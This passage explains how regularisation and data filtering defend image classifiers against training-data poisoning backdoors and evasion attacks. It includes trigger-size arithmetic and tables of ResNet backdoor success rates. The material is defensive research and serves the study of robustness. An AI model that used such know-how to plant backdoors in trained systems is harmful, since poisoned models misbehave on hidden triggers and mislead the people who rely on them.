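One study tested linear classifiers and Gaussian-kernel SVMs on pairs of image classes. Each pair had 1,500 training images, usually with 10% of them poisoned. Strongly regularised classifiers learned the trigger slowly. With some settings, the classifier was accurate on clean images and the backdoor mostly failed. There were fewer such settings when the trigger was larger or more visible.

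Suppose a patch has to lower a linear classifier's score from 2 to zero by turning black pixels white. The weights on those pixels must then add up to −2. For a 3 by 3 patch, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is 0.44, with a weight of about −0.22 on each pixel. For a 6 by 6 patch, it is only 0.11, with about −0.06 on each. A penalty on squared weights can therefore keep the classifier from learning a small trigger while having little effect on a large one.

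Adding the trigger to a new image changes only a few pixels, like a sparse evasion attack chosen in advance. If no pixel's weight can exceed 0.1 in absolute value, a nine-pixel trigger can move the score by at most 0.9, even if the training data is poisoned. Weight bounds like those of Sec-SVM should therefore limit the effect of small triggers on a linear classifier, although Demontis and colleagues designed them against evasion and did not test them on backdoors.

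For neural networks, Cinà and colleagues varied the size of the network and the length of training instead of a weight penalty. They fine-tuned networks on photographs in ten classes:

| Network | Clean accuracy, 5% poisoned | Backdoor success, 5% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 15% poisoned | Backdoor success, 15% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 epochs | 95.9% | 41.6% | 95.7% | 88.0% |
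| ResNet-18, 50 epochs | 97.4% | 52.6% | 97.2% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-50, 10 epochs | 97.8% | 72.0% | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-50, 50 epochs | 98.8% | 80.7% | 98.9% | 95.1% |

With 5% of the data poisoned, the smaller network and the shorter training both made the backdoor less reliable, but lowered clean accuracy by one to three points. With 15% poisoned, the backdoor worked on at least 88% of images in every case. Size has the opposite effect in adversarial training against evasion, where larger networks are usually more robust. A larger network has more capacity to learn a boundary that resists altered inputs, but also to learn an extra rule about a patch.

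### The two uses compared

For a linear classifier, the main differences are:

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the penalty limits | Movement of the score when the input changes | Movement of the weights when the data change |
| Size of the limit | ε × dual norm of the weights | pR²/λ, for an L2 penalty and the hinge loss |
| Norm to penalise | The dual of the norm that measures the attacker's changes | L2 for stable weights; L1 can also protect accuracy if λ is well chosen |
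| Data for choosing λ | Examples altered by a simulated attack | Clean examples that the attacker could not alter |
| How the defence fails | The attacker makes more changes, or changes that the chosen norm measures badly | The attacker supplies more of the data or uses a larger trigger, or the trusted set is unrepresentative |

Other defences against poisoning work on the training set itself. Data filtering removes examples that look out of place, label sanitisation corrects suspicious labels, and robust statistics uses estimates that a minority of bad values cannot move far. For example, replacing the 5 in 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 100 raises the mean from 3 to 22 but leaves the median at 3. These defences don't stop evasion, because the training data are already clean and the attacker changes only a later input. A defender could also screen incoming inputs for oddities, but that requires a separate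 detector, which the attacker can also try to evade.

Filtering has its own weaknesses. According to Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, outlier detection works against attackers who have not planned for it, and label sanitisation can fail when poisoned points support one another. They also cite tests by Koh and colleagues on a linear SVM, in which a stronger L2 penalty sometimes made outlier detectors less effective. A defender who combines filtering with regularisation should therefore choose λ with the filter already in place.

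### Whether one λ can serve both purposes

A single regularisation strength λ can help against both poisoning and evasion, since both usually require a stronger penalty than cross-validation on clean data would choose. But the best value may differ between the two, because for poisoning it depends on how much of the training data the attacker controls, and for evasion on how far the attacker can change an input. Once all the poisoned data has been removed, the defender no longer needs a large λ against poisoning but may still need one against evasion.

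The form of the penalty can also put the two defences in conflict. An L1 penalty helps against an evader who changes every feature slightly, but it makes the choice of features easier to poison. In Gaussian-kernel SVMs, Cinà and colleagues found that a smaller γ, which makes the function smoother, slowed the learning of backdoors. But Yadav and colleagues found that image classifiers were harder to evade with a larger γ. The two groups used different data and models, so their results only suggest that one setting may not suit both threats.

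A defender who expects both poisoning and evasion could simulate evasion on the trusted examples and choose the λ with the best accuracy on the altered and unaltered versions together. Sec-SVM was tuned with a similar criterion, but on ordinary training data, where poisoned examples would distort the result. The method should suit linear classifiers and small networks best. The networks of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had two hidden layers and no normalisation. In a network with normalisation layers, a larger λ may do little to limit either attacker.
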